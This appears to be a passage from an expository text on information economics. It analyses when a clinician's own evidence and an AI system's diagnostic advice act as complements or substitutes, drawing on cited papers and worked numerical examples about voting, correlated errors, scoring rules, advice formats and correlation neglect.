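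If the signals are substitutes in every decision, no combination of their results can raise the probability above the level that the strongest single result gives. After that result, the other signal cannot lower the probability either, because the possible new probabilities must average to the current one.

Two signals that each have two possible results can meet this condition in two ways. In the first, one signal gives the strongest evidence in both directions, and the other never adds anything to it. An example is an AI that copies the clinician's notes, with or without random errors.

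In the second case, one signal can give the strongest evidence for one state, the other signal can give the strongest evidence for the other state, and these two results never occur together. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) gives symptom rates that can illustrate this. Cough occurs in 90% of patients with Covid and 50% of patients with flu, while fever occurs in 50% and 90%. If the two diseases are equally likely, the absence of fever raises the probability of Covid to 83%, and the absence of cough raises the probability of flu to 83%. If every patient has at least one of the symptoms, a patient without fever must have a cough, so checking for a cough adds no information. The same holds for checking for fever in a patient without a cough. The two symptoms are then substitutes in every decision.

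Very small changes can break these patterns. Suppose a clinician's finding is right for 80% of patients in each state and an AI copies it exactly. If the AI changes slightly, both might be right for 79% of patients, both wrong for 19%, and each right alone for 1%. Each is still 80% accurate, but when they agree they are right 80.6% of the time. They are now complements for a treatment that is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80.5%.

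Signals that are complements remain so when the probabilities change slightly. In the table of markers, two high results occur in 20% of patients with A and 30% of those with B. The reversal remains as long as the first percentage is below the second, so a modest error in estimating either would not remove it.

Most pairs are neither complements nor substitutes in every decision. Two informative, conditionally independent signals with two possible results each meet neither condition unless one of them can reveal the state. Two positive results reinforce each other, so there is no reversal, and each signal adds information after any result of the other. In the rare-disease example, the AI flag was worth 20.05 alone and 28.45 with the examination. If treating a healthy patient did so little harm that treatment was worthwhile whenever the probability of disease exceeded 0.1%, the flag would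 be worth about 69 alone and 20 with the examination. Chen and Waggoner object to the 2013 definition because it cannot classify the many pairs whose relation depends on the decision.

With more states or more possible results, general versions of both conditions are still necessary but no longer sufficient. Suppose that in a tenth of cases both markers reach extreme levels that each reveal the patient's condition, and that the other cases follow the table. After an extreme result the other marker adds nothing, as substitutes require. Two moderately high markers still favour B, which is the reversal that complements require. Yet whether the markers are complements or substitutes depends on the decision. For accuracy, each adds 0.095 alone and 0.135 when the other is already known, so they are complements. For a treatment that is worthwhile only if the probability of A exceeds 90%, only an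 extreme result can justify treatment. Both markers identify the same patients, so the second adds nothing and they are substitutes.

### Voting and averaging

A person who combines opinions by counting or averaging them cannot make full use of a reversal. Suppose the AI and the clinician each vote for A if their own marker is high and for B if it is normal. The best diagnosis is A when there is exactly one vote for A, and B when there are none or two. No ordinary voting rule does this, because an extra vote for A never makes a diagnosis of A less likely under such a rule. The best ordinary rule here is to diagnose A unless both vote for B, which is right 65% of the time, compared with 70% for the best diagnosis. If A needed both votes, the diagnosis would be right only 45% of the time.

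Unequal weights do not solve the problem. Suppose the clinician adds w_F points if the AI's marker is high and w_H points if hers is high, and diagnoses A if the total exceeds c. For her to diagnose A when either marker alone is high, w_F and w_H must each exceed c. For her to diagnose B when neither is high, c must be zero or more. But then w_F + w_H also exceeds c, so she wrongly diagnoses A when both are high.

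Simple averaging can do a lot of harm in this example. Suppose the AI reports the probability of A given its own marker, and the clinician averages this with the probability given hers. The average is 54.5% when both markers are high, 49.5% when one is, and 44.4% when neither is. If she diagnoses A whenever the average exceeds 50%, she diagnoses A only when both markers are high, even though B is more likely in that case. She is right 45% of the time, which is worse than guessing or using either marker alone.

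A clinician who applied Bayes' rule as though the markers were conditionally independent would make the same diagnoses. To benefit from a reversal, the clinician has to know what the two markers indicate together. The AI could tell her, for example, that its marker is high and that she should suspect B if hers is also high.

Recommendations leave out how strong the evidence is, so they can mislead even when combining findings doesn't reverse what each one indicates. Suppose two advisers each see one of two conditionally independent findings. Each finding is right 70% of the time, the prior probability of disease is 50%, and treatment is worthwhile only above 80%. If both findings are positive, each adviser puts the probability of disease at 70% and recommends against treatment. Given both findings, the probability is 84%, so the clinician should treat despite the unanimous recommendation.

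### Keeping accuracy fixed and changing the correlation

Chopra argues that the 2013 definition is too narrow, and gives an example of two tests that are never wrong about the same patient. Suppose half of patients have the disease, and each test is right for five in six patients, both among those who have it and among those who don't. The tests agree on two-thirds of patients, and are always right when they agree. By that definition, they are still not complements in every decision, because neither test's result reverses the meaning of the other's. Adding the second test doesn't improve accuracy either, because when the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

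Under Chopra's alternative definition, two signals are complements if together they are at least as valuable in every decision as a conditionally independent pair with the same accuracies. The two tests meet this definition, which is meant to separate the effect of correlation from the effect of a change in beliefs. Suppose two men have the same probability of disease, one because a screening result raised it and the other because of his family history. A further test that rarely repeats the screening's false alarms is worth more to the first man.

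By this standard, conditionally independent signals are always neutral. The increase from 20.05 to 28.45 in the rare-disease example comes entirely from how the examination changes the clinician's beliefs before she sees the flag. The 2013 definition is more useful to a hospital that wants to know whether its clinicians' findings raise or lower the value of a given format, while Chopra's is more useful to a developer who can change which patients the AI gets wrong.

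*Diversity, Disagreement, and Information Aggregation* (Cheng and Börgers, 2024) examines all the ways in which two advisers' reports can be related when each adviser's accuracy is fixed. There are two equally likely states, and each adviser reports one of them. In one example, the stronger adviser is right 80% of the time and the weaker one 60%, whichever state is true. The table shows four possible relations between the advisers' errors.

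| Relation between the errors | How often they agree | Both right when they agree | Stronger adviser right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker adviser is a noisy copy of the stronger | 66.7% | 80% | 80% |
| Conditionally independent | 56% | 85.7% | 72.7% |
| More disagreement | 45.3% | 94.1% | 68.3% |
| Never both wrong | 40% | 100% | 66.7% |

The noisy copy is the worst case for every decision, because the decision-maker can then do no better than ignore the weaker adviser, an option she always has. Cheng and Börgers prove that, for any fixed accuracies, it is the only relation between the two reports that is worst for every decision. It is also the only one that makes the reports substitutes in every decision.

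Independence is never the best case. In the table, each probability for independent errors (second row) is the average of those for the noisy copy (first row) and the third row. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether the first or third row applies to each patient. A clinician who can't see the coin faces the second row's probabilities. Seeing it could not make her worse off, so the average value of the first and third rows is at least the value of the second. Since the first row has the lowest value, the third must be at least as valuable as the second, whatever the decision.

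The same step improves any relation in which every combination of reports can occur in both states. A relation can therefore be impossible to improve only if some combination cannot occur in at least one state. In the last row of the table, for example, the advisers never both report the wrong state, so their report is correct whenever they agree.

These improvements need not raise accuracy. In all four rows, the clinician should follow the stronger adviser whenever the two disagree, so she is right 80% of the time. If she were the stronger adviser, the AI could be right about every patient she misdiagnosed and still not improve her diagnoses, because she could not tell those patients from the ones it got wrong. The improvements help with decisions that need more certainty. If a treatment is worthwhile only when she is more than 90% certain of the diagnosis, she could never justify it in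 the first two rows but could in the last two.

### Learning from disagreement

In the table, frequent disagreement helps because it makes agreement more convincing. Disagreement is also evidence about the state if it is more common in one state than in the other. Cheng and Börgers give an extreme example in which each adviser's report on its own is no better than a coin toss, but the two reports together reveal the state because they always disagree in one state and always agree in the other. Cryptographers use the same principle to split a secret into parts that are useless separately.

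Similar relations can be better than independence when both advisers are only slightly informative. For example, exactly one of the two blood markers is high in 80% of patients with A and 40% of patients with B, so disagreement favours A. Together, the markers give 70% accuracy. They would give only 55.5% if they were just as informative individually but conditionally independent.

More disagreement between advisers is not always better. Two advisers who each do no better than a coin toss and always disagree provide no information. Cheng and Börgers also find that there is often no single best relation between the advisers' signals. When both advisers are right more than half the time in each state, and their accuracies differ in each state, there are at least two relations for which no other relation is better for every decision. One has as much disagreement as possible in the first state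 and as little as possible in the second, the other has the opposite pattern, and which is more useful depends on the decision.

These results assume honest advisers and, for the most part, two states and two possible reports. Cheng and Börgers acknowledge that some of the relations may not be available in practice. A hospital choosing between AI systems cannot arrange for one to be wrong only about patients its clinicians diagnose correctly.

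Chopra shows that, for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors, less correlation does not always make a second source more useful. Suppose the clinician's error has a standard deviation of 1, the AI's error has a standard deviation of 2, and the correlation between the errors is ρ. The precision of the best combined estimate (one divided by its error variance) is then (5 − 4ρ) / (4 − 4ρ²).

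| Correlation between errors | Precision of the best combined estimate |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.33 |
| 0 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.95 | 3.08 |

The clinician's estimate alone has a precision of 1, so the AI adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5. Above 0.8, it adds more than an AI with independent errors would. At such high correlations, the two errors usually have the same sign and the AI's is usually larger, so the gap between the estimates indicates the direction and rough size of the clinician's own error. To use this, she has to move her estimate away from the AI's. At a correlation of 0.95, the best combination is 1.75 times her estimate minus 0.75 times the AI's. An ordinary average, with positive weights on both, would miss the benefit.

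All these gains depend on knowing how the sources' errors are correlated, but a hospital may know only how accurate each source is. De Oliveira and colleagues look for the decision rule with the highest worst-case payoff across all possible correlations. With two states and two actions, that rule is to use the better source and ignore the other.

In their example, which uses the symptom rates given earlier, a Covid treatment has a payoff of 30 for a patient with Covid and −20 for a patient with flu. Treating everyone with a cough has an expected payoff of 8.5, no matter how cough and fever are related. If the symptoms were conditionally independent, the best rule would be to also treat patients with neither symptom, which would raise the expected payoff to 8.75. But if all the patients with neither symptom had flu, the expected payoff of that rule could fall to 7.5.

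This standard is cautious because it protects against the worst possible correlation, even if that correlation is unlikely. The best plan under it may still use different sources for different choices. De Oliveira and colleagues add a flu treatment whose payoffs are added to those of the Covid treatment. Using one symptom to decide on both treatments guarantees 15, while using cough for the Covid treatment and fever for the flu treatment guarantees 17.

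## How the decision at hand changes the answer

Temperature and dew point are complements for a commuter deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Chen and Waggoner point out that they may be substitutes when the same commuter decides how warmly to dress, since either one gives a fair idea of how it will feel outside. Similarly, the share prices of two technology companies may be substitutes for an investor considering a fund that tracks the whole sector, because each price indicates how the sector is doing. They may be complements for an investor choosing between the two companies.

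Chen and Waggoner define complements and substitutes for a fixed decision problem, whereas the 2013 definition requires the relation to hold in every decision problem. A hospital that uses Chen and Waggoner's definition has to say which decision an advice format is for before it can ask whether the format complements its clinicians' evidence.

### One pair of signals at different thresholds

The rare-disease example from Amin and colleagues shows how much the decision matters. A positive result from either the examination or the AI flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and positive results from both raise it to 83.1%.

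Suppose treating a patient who has the disease has a payoff of 1, and the harm of treating a healthy patient varies with the treatment. If treatment is worthwhile only when the probability of disease exceeds t, that harm is t/(1 − t). The table gives the value of the AI flag per 100,000 patients.

| Treat above | Flag alone | Flag with the examination | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0 | 10.6 | complements |
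| 1% | 59.9 | 11.0 | substitutes |
| 3% | 39.1 | 9.6 | substitutes |
| 5% | 17.4 | 31.1 | complements |
| 50% | 0 | 39.0 | complements |
| 90% | 0 | 0 | neither |

If treatment is justified only when the probability of disease is above 50%, one positive result is too weak to justify it but two are enough, so the flag has value only alongside the examination. If the threshold is 0.02%, the treatment is so harmless that everyone should get it by default. One clear result leaves the probability of disease at 0.03%, still high enough to treat, and only two clear results justify leaving a patient untreated. The signals are therefore complements at both ends of the range, because changing the default action takes both results.

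The flag and the examination switch from substitutes to complements as the threshold rises past about 4.4%. On both sides of that point, a clinician who adds the flag to her examination misses 21 patients with the disease and spares 989 healthy ones, as in the original example. At a 3% threshold, sparing those 989 is worth as much as detecting 30.6 patients with the disease, for a net gain of 9.6. At 5%, it is worth 52.1, for a net gain of 31.1. The flag's standalone value falls as the threshold rises, because its 999 false alarms count more heavily against it.

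Thresholds used in practice fall on both sides of this switching point. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, uses a 3% risk of cancer as the general threshold for urgent referral. Few recommendations in its previous guideline corresponded to a risk below 5%. If the disease in the example were a cancer and the action a referral, lowering the threshold from 5% to 3% would turn the AI flag from a complement into a substitute, even with the same AI, clinician and patients.

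### Decision boundaries

The possible beliefs about a patient fall into regions, with one action best in each. In the rare-disease example with a 50% threshold, that threshold is the boundary between leaving the patient untreated and treating. Shah and colleagues prove that a signal that is a substitute must change the choice by itself, so it must move the decision-maker's belief across such a boundary.

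Their proof separates two opposing forces. Let V(b) be the expected payoff of the best action at belief b, and let g(b) be the expected payoff for someone at belief b who will also see F before acting. The value of F at that belief is g(b) − V(b). If H moves the belief from b to b′, the average change in the value of F is

( E[g(b′)] − g(b) ) − ( E[V(b′)] − V(b) ).

Neither bracket can be negative, because g and V are both convex and the new beliefs average to the old one. Shah and colleagues call the first bracket the complement force and the second the substitute force. The substitute force is the standalone value of H, so it is zero when H alone cannot change the action. If the signals are conditionally independent, the complement force is v(H|F), the value of H to someone who already has F.

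In a clinical version of the example, a patient has condition A, B or C, and the clinician can give treatment A, give treatment B or just observe.

| Action | Patient has A | Patient has B | Patient has C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Observe | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The clinician has the result of test A, which is positive for 75% of patients with condition A and 25% of patients without it. The AI offers the result of test B, which is equally accurate for condition B. The tests are conditionally independent. The value of test B depends on how likely each condition was before either test.

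| Probabilities of A, B and C | Test A alone | Test B alone | Test B with test A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11, 2/11, 8/11 | 0 | 3/44 (0.07) | 15/176 (0.09) |
| 1/4, 1/6, 7/12 | 11/16 (0.69) | 1/16 (0.06) | 9/64 (0.14) |
| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 5/2 (2.50) | 5/2 (2.50) | 3/32 (0.09) |

In the first row, condition C is so likely that the clinician should observe the patient regardless of the result of test A. Test A therefore has no value by itself, but it raises the value of test B by a quarter. A negative test A makes condition A less likely, so a positive test B is then a stronger reason to give treatment B.

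In the last row, treatments A and B are equally good before any test, and either test can break the tie. Once test A has broken it, test B adds little. If test A is positive, the clinician has no reason to abandon treatment A, whatever test B shows. If test A is negative, treatment B is best unless test B is also negative, in which case observing is slightly better.

Crossing a boundary is necessary but not sufficient for substitution. In the middle row, the best action changes from observing to treatment A after a positive test A, and to treatment B after a positive test B. The complement force is 49/64 and the substitute force is 44/64, so test B more than doubles in value. Shah and colleagues suggest that sources tend to be complements when they cross different boundaries and substitutes when they cross the same one, though they have not proved a precise rule.

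The tests can also switch from complements to substitutes before the best action changes. Suppose the probability of A rises from the 25% in the middle row while that of C falls by the same amount. The tests become substitutes when the probability of A reaches about 35%, but without any test, observing remains the best action until it reaches 36.7%.

For a fixed decision and prior, the interaction between two sources is symmetric, so if A is a substitute for B, then B is a substitute for A. This rules out a possibility that Shah and colleagues also suggest, that A might be a substitute for B while B is a complement to A.

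### Correlated sources

The two-force formula calculates F's value at each new belief by assuming that F's error rates don't depend on what H showed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this gives the real interaction only if the signals are conditionally independent. If they aren't, the theorems still hold for the formula, but the formula may no longer measure the second source's value.

At the original treatment threshold of 4.8%, the formula gives the AI that copies the clinician's notes a value of 28.45 to a clinician who has examined the patient, but its actual value to her is zero. The formula overstates the value because this AI has the same error rates as the AI with independent evidence.

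A more direct argument works for any correlation. If advice alone would never change the decision, then v(F) = 0. For someone who uses advice optimally, v(F|H) is never negative. Therefore

v(F|H) ≥ 0 = v(F),

and the advice cannot be a substitute for anything the clinician knows. It may still be useless to her. With a 50% threshold, the copying AI is worth nothing alone and nothing with the examination. But a low standalone value is never a sign that her own evidence will reduce the value further, and a format that changes no decisions in a standalone test may be a strong complement, as the atypical-case flag was.

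To apply this argument, a hospital needs to know when advice has no standalone value. De Lara and Gossner (2019) prove in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* that advice has none exactly when some action that is best at the prior remains best after every possible message. Their example has two states and a cautious action that yields a payoff of 2 in both. One alternative yields 3 in the first state and nothing in the second, and another yields nothing in the first and 2.5 in the second. The cautious action is best when the probability of the second state is between 1/3 and 4/5. If that probability starts at 1/2, evidence that always leaves it in this range has no value, however much it changes the belief.

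The symmetry of the interaction extends the argument to the clinician's own evidence. If her examination alone would never change the decision, v(H) = 0, and again the advice cannot be a substitute. More generally, because v(H|F) cannot be negative,

v(F|H) ≥ v(F) − v(H).

So her evidence can reduce the value of advice by at most what that evidence is worth alone. The atypical-case example shows the largest possible reduction. The AI verdict was worth 0.25 alone and her finding 0.19, so the verdict added only 0.06 to what she already had. This bound is useful for triage decisions where staff have little evidence of their own, because advice that is valuable alone must then keep almost all of its value when staff combine it with what they know.

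### Decisions without boundaries

Shah and colleagues' boundary result depends on the number of actions being limited. When someone reports a probability and is scored on its accuracy, any change in belief, however small, changes the best report. Whether two signals are complements or substitutes then depends on how the scoring rule rewards changes in belief across the range of probabilities.

Chen and Waggoner compare two standard scoring rules. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and the quadratic score penalises squared errors. Suppose the prior probability of disease is 90%, and the AI and the clinician each have a conditionally independent signal that is right 80% of the time, whether or not the patient has the disease.

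| Scoring rule | AI signal alone | AI signal with the clinician's |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (bits) | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Quadratic | 0.030 | 0.038 |

The signals are substitutes under one scoring rule and complements under the other. A team comparing AI systems could therefore change only the scoring rule and reach the opposite conclusion about whether clinicians' evidence reduces the value of the AI's evidence.

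Under the logarithmic score, conditionally independent signals are never complements. The value of F under this score is the uncertainty about F's message minus the uncertainty about it that remains once the state is known. Seeing H reduces the first quantity because it makes F's message easier to predict. It leaves the second unchanged because H gives no further information about F once the state is known. Seeing H therefore cannot raise the value of F.

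The quadratic score does not guarantee this. In the example, one negative signal lowers the probability of disease from 90% to 69%, and a second lowers it to 36%. The second drop is larger, and squaring errors gives large changes extra weight.

A different pair of signals shows the effect of adding a sharp boundary. Suppose a drug is unsafe for patients with either of two independent risk factors, each present in half of patients, so it is unsafe for 75% of them. The AI detects one factor and the clinician detects the other. If a forecast of whether the drug is unsafe is scored with a quadratic rule, each signal improves the expected score by 0.125 alone and by 0.25 when the other is already known, so the signals are complements.

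Now suppose the clinician must decide whether to withhold the drug, with a payoff of 0.25 for withholding it when it is unsafe, −0.75 for withholding it when it is safe, and 0 for giving it. Withholding is worthwhile when the probability that the drug is unsafe exceeds 75%, which is exactly her estimate before any test. Each signal is again worth 0.125 alone, but it adds only 0.0625 once she has the other, because either risk factor is enough to justify withholding.

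### Hiding part of a signal

An advice format may show only some of the information in an AI's full analysis. Chen and Waggoner show that leaving out one piece of information can change whether the AI's evidence complements or substitutes for the clinician's.

In a clinical version of their example, a clinician must diagnose two unrelated diseases, each present in half of patients. A correct answer is worth 1.2 points for the first disease and 1 point for the second. The AI's report includes the result of a conclusive test for the first disease, which the clinician has already seen. The report also includes one marker for the second disease, and the clinician has measured another. The patient has the second disease exactly when the two markers differ, and neither marker is informative alone.

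| Format | Value alone | Value with the clinician's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Test result only | 0.6 | 0 |
| Marker only | 0 | 0.5 |

The full report is a substitute for her evidence. If the points for the two diseases were swapped, the report would be worth 0.5 alone and 0.6 with her evidence, making it a complement. Classifying the report as a whole misses that its two parts behave in opposite ways. If the screen has room for only one item, judging each item on its own would favour the test result, although only the marker helps her.

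In Chen and Waggoner's argument, a seller of information can make a signal either a substitute or a complement by withholding part of it. The designer of an advice format can do the same. The clinician gains 0.5 whether or not the report includes the test result, so withholding it only makes the report shorter.

To deal with such cases, they define weak, moderate and strong versions of substitutes and complements. Two signals are *weak substitutes* if each, taken whole, is worth no more when the other is available. This version suits a report that a hospital can only show in full or withhold. The other versions also consider a shortened format, F′, made from the full report F, and require

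v(F) − v(F′) ≥ v(F,H) − v(F′,H).

The left side is what someone without private information loses when F′ replaces F, and the right side is what the clinician loses. For *moderate substitutes*, the inequality must hold for every F′ that merges some of the messages in F, such as a verdict computed from a probability. For *strong substitutes*, it must also hold when F′ adds random noise. Both definitions also require the same condition with F and H exchanged. Reversing the inequalities gives the three versions of complements.

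The full report does not meet the condition for moderate substitutes. If it is cut down to the test result, an outsider loses nothing but the clinician loses 0.5. When signals meet the condition, a hospital can test a shortened format on people without private information and treat their loss as an upper limit on what its clinicians would lose. The hospital would have to check the condition for each decision, because Chen and Waggoner prove that signals are moderate substitutes in every decision only if each signal alone leads to the same belief as all of them together.

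AI evidence that is a substitute overall can also complement the clinician's evidence for some patients. Suppose the AI and the clinician both know the diagnosis for 80% of patients. For the other 20%, each sees one of two markers, and the disease is present exactly when the markers differ. If half of patients have the disease and the payoff is accuracy, the AI's full evidence raises accuracy from 50% to 90% when used alone, but only from 90% to 100% when added to the clinician's, so it is a substitute overall. The AI's probability of disease would also raise accuracy to 90% when used alone, but it wouldn't help the clinician, because it would be 50% for all the patients she is unsure about. Telling her the AI's marker would settle all of those cases.

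In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) require two people's signals to be weak substitutes within every group of cases that partial information about those signals could single out. They prove that if the signals meet this condition and the two people exchange estimates until they nearly agree, their estimates will be close to the one they would reach by pooling all their evidence. Without this condition, two people can both start at 50% and learn nothing by exchanging probabilities, even though their combined evidence would reveal the answer.

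*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same condition to advice from AI systems and defines it relative to the user's own payoffs. The condition concerns estimates of each available action's expected payoff, so the same AI and user may meet it for one set of payoffs and not for another. The guarantee is loose. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the user and the AI must agree to within one millionth before it ensures that the user's estimates are within 0.1 of the best ones.

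### One format for several decisions

Clinicians often use the same advice for more than one decision. In the rare-disease example, the AI might produce a score with three levels. The score is high for 50% of patients with the disease and 0.1% of those without it, and it is high or middle for 90% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it. A designer could show a strict alert for high scores only, or a broad alert for high and middle scores. Both alerts are conditionally independent of the examination. The clinician must decide whether to refer the patient, with a 3% threshold, and whether to give a hazardous treatment, with a 50% threshold.

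| Format | Referral, alone | Referral, with examination | Treatment, alone | Treatment, with examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict alert | 46.9 | 11.9 | 0 | 34.0 |
| Broad alert | 0 | 20.8 | 0 | 0 |

For referral, the broad alert is more useful than the strict one to a clinician who has examined the patient, although the strict alert would do better if each were evaluated alone. The broad alert has too many false alarms to justify a referral by itself. But if she doesn't refer patients with suspicious examinations when the alert is absent, she avoids referring 899 healthy patients and misses 7 with the disease. For the hazardous treatment, the strict alert is better, because even when the examination and the broad alert are both positive, the probability of disease is only 39%.

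Wang distinguishes between choosing a source separately for each decision and choosing one source for a whole set of decisions. If we add the payoffs from referral and treatment, the strict alert is the better single choice, with a total of 45.9 against 20.8 for the broad alert. Using the broad alert for referral and the strict one for treatment would give 54.8. Showing the clinician the score would give 66.7 (32.7 for referral and 34.0 for treatment), because she could apply a different cut-off to each decision and combine the score with her own finding.

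## Evidence that the human and the AI share

Both alerts in the referral example were conditionally independent of the clinician's examination. Real advice often lacks this independence because the AI and the clinician have read the same scan or notes. The AI that copied her notes was the extreme case, since it added no new information. More often, only some of the AI's evidence is new to her, and the format of the advice affects how much of that new evidence she can use.

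### A model of overlapping evidence

Let the state, Y, be the severity of a patient's disease, measured in standard deviations above or below the average patient. The clinician estimates Y, and her loss is the squared error.

Amin and colleagues divide all the observable evidence about the patient into small pieces called cues. Each cue equals the true severity plus normally distributed noise that is independent across cues. The clinician and the AI each observe some of the cues, and they may have a few or many in common. H is the average of the clinician's cues, and F, the AI's full verdict, is the average of the AI's cues.

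Every cue has the same precision (one divided by the variance of its noise), so the precision of an average is proportional to the number of cues in it. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the clinician's average and τ_F that of the AI's. When sources are independent, their precisions add, and the expected squared error of the best estimate is one divided by the total. Without advice, the clinician's expected squared error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

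The *overlap coefficient*, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the clinician already has. If H is too high by some amount, F is on average too high by λ times that amount. Subtracting λH from F removes this connection, and dividing by 1 − λ puts the result back on the scale of Y:

N = (F − λH) / (1 − λ).

N is the part of the advice that is new to someone who has H. Since F = λH + (1 − λ)N, and the noise in H is unrelated to the noise in N, the variance of the noise in F is λ²/τ_H + (1 − λ)²/τ_N. Solving for the precision of the new part gives

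τ_N = (1 − λ)² / (1/τ_F − λ²/τ_H).

For a clinician who uses the verdict optimally, its marginal value is the reduction in her expected error:

v(F|H) = 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) − 1/(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_N).

This value rises with the AI's precision and falls as the overlap grows or the clinician's own evidence becomes more precise.

### Full verdict or new evidence only

In a simple example, the prior has a precision of 1 and each cue has a precision of 0.1. The clinician has ten cues, so their combined precision is 1. The AI has fifteen cues, nine of which she has also seen. One advice format reports the AI's verdict based on all fifteen, which has a precision of 1.5 and an overlap of 0.6 (nine of fifteen cues). A second format reports only the average of the six cues she hasn't seen, so it has a precision of 0.6 and no overlap.

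| Format | Expected error alone | Expected error with the clinician's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Full verdict | 0.400 | 0.397 |
| New evidence only | 0.625 | 0.385 |

The full verdict is much more valuable than the new-evidence report when used alone (0.600 versus 0.375), but slightly less valuable when the clinician has her own evidence (0.103 versus 0.115). Both formats are substitutes for her evidence, since extra precision reduces the error by less when she already has some, but the verdict loses more of its value.

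The verdict helps the clinician less than the new-evidence report, even though it includes all six new cues, because it combines them with nine she already has in a single number. She can try to remove the old cues by subtracting her own average, but that average covers ten cues and the AI used only nine of them. If the tenth is unusually high, she subtracts too much. The new evidence she can extract has a precision of 0.52 instead of 0.6. She could separate old from new exactly only if the AI had all of her cues or none of them. If it had only some, the new-evidence report helps her more.

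The reversal also holds for losses other than squared error. The clinician's evidence combined with the verdict is as informative as a single normal signal with a precision of 1.52. Combined with the new-evidence report, it is as informative as one with a precision of 1.6. A more precise normal signal Blackwell dominates a less precise one, so the report is at least as valuable to this clinician as the verdict in every decision about severity. For someone without her evidence, the verdict is at least as valuable as the report in every such decision.

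Sending only new evidence requires knowing what the clinician has seen, and the advantage here is so small that one mistake can erase it. Suppose the report repeats one cue the clinician has and omits one she lacks. Even if she ignores the repeat, she gains only five new cues, and her expected error is 0.400, which is worse than with the verdict. The designer can also reach an expected error of 0.385 by giving her the full verdict and telling her which inputs the AI used. If she remembers the value of each of her own cues, she can then subtract the nine that she and the AI share.

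### Counting the same evidence twice

Few people would do these subtractions. A person with correlation neglect knows how precise each source is but treats the sources as independent. With μ₀ for the prior mean and T for τ₀ + τ_H + τ_F, her estimate is

(τ₀μ₀ + τ_H H + τ_F F) / T.

Her expected squared error follows from the errors in the three terms. If they really were independent, it would be 1/T. The overlap adds twice the covariance between the errors in H and F, multiplied by their weights, τ_H/T and τ_F/T. That covariance is λ/τ_H, so

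expected error = 1/T + 2λτ_F/T².

In the example, the first term is 0.286 and the second is 0.147, for a total of 0.433. That is better than the 0.500 she would get without advice but worse than the 0.400 the AI gets alone. She will also be overconfident, because she thinks her expected error is 0.286.

The new-evidence report contains no overlap for the user to neglect, so her error stays at 0.385. The difference in error between the formats is 0.048 for her, compared with 0.012 for an optimal user.

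Correlation neglect can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the clinician's cues average 2, which gives her an estimate of 1.0 after allowing for the prior mean of 0. The AI's verdict is 1.2. The part of the verdict that is new to her is (1.2 − 0.6 × 2)/0.4 = 0, which indicates an average patient, so she should lower her estimate to 0.79. If she treats the verdict as independent of her cues, she takes it as further evidence that the patient is well above average and raises her estimate to 1.09.

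A clinician who mistakes the new-evidence report for a full verdict, and weights it as if its precision were 1.5, has an expected error of 0.469. When a report leaves out shared evidence, the reader therefore has to be told how little evidence it contains.

Amin and colleagues prove a general formula for how much such mistakes reduce the benefit of advice. Under squared error, the benefit a person actually gets is v(F|H) minus the average squared distance between her estimate and the best one. For the full verdict, the benefit is 0.103 − 0.036 = 0.067. A similar formula holds for logarithmic loss, with a different measure of distance. Advice does harm when the distance term exceeds v(F|H).

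### Impairment, improvement and automation

A person with correlation neglect does worse with the verdict than without it when

1/T + 2λτ_F/T² > 1/(τ₀ + τ_H).

Multiplying out and cancelling reduces this to

τ_F < (2λ − 1)(τ₀ + τ_H).

If less than half of the AI's evidence is old, the right-hand side is negative, so the verdict always improves her estimates. If more than half is old, a weak AI makes them worse. With the overlap of 0.6, the AI needs a precision above 0.4 to help.

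The same steps show when the AI alone does better than the clinician who uses it:

2λτ_F(τ₀ + τ_F) > τ_H(τ₀ + τ_H + τ_F).

In the example, this happens once the AI's precision exceeds 1.21. Between 0.4 and 1.21, the clinician with the verdict does better than either the clinician or the AI alone. The next table keeps the overlap at 0.6 and varies the AI's precision. The clinician's expected error without advice is 0.500 throughout.

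| AI precision | AI alone | Verdict, with correlation neglect | Verdict, used optimally | New evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.504 | 0.492 | 0.481 |
| 0.8 | 0.556 | 0.480 | 0.459 | 0.431 |
| 1.5 | 0.400 | 0.433 | 0.397 | 0.385 |

Raising the overlap λ narrows the range in which the clinician and the AI together do better than either alone, and the range disappears when λ reaches ½ + τ_H/(2(τ₀ + τ_H)), which is 0.75 here. At an overlap of 0.8, with the AI as precise as the clinician, the expected error is 0.500 for either alone and 0.511 for the two together.

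Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap between an AI's evidence and a clinician's need not shrink as the AI improves. If the AI improves by drawing more cues at random from a fixed pool, such as all the text in the medical record, a clinician who knows 60% of the pool will have seen about 60% of the AI's cues, however many it draws. The overlap changes if the AI gains a new source of evidence, such as a sensor, or if clinicians shift their attention. Developers could also change it by training a system to predict what clinicians miss.

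Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually becomes the best choice if AI keeps improving and people keep neglecting correlation. This holds only if the cues that the AI could ever read are informative enough. If their combined precision were 1, the AI's precision would never reach 1.21, and the clinician with the verdict would remain the better choice. The conclusion also doesn't apply to someone who combines the evidence optimally, because she never does worse than the AI alone.

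The thresholds depend on the assumptions that the noise is normal, the loss is squared error, and the cues are independent once severity is known. They also depend on the clinician knowing the precision of both sources and the AI reporting its average without distortion. Amin and colleagues show that using cues of unequal precision changes the results little. Large departures from normality could change them more, since the earlier examples with yes-or-no signals included pairs whose evidence was worth more together than apart. No clinical study has measured λ directly, but several experiments bear on whether people overlook shared evidence.

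### Radiologists with AI predictions

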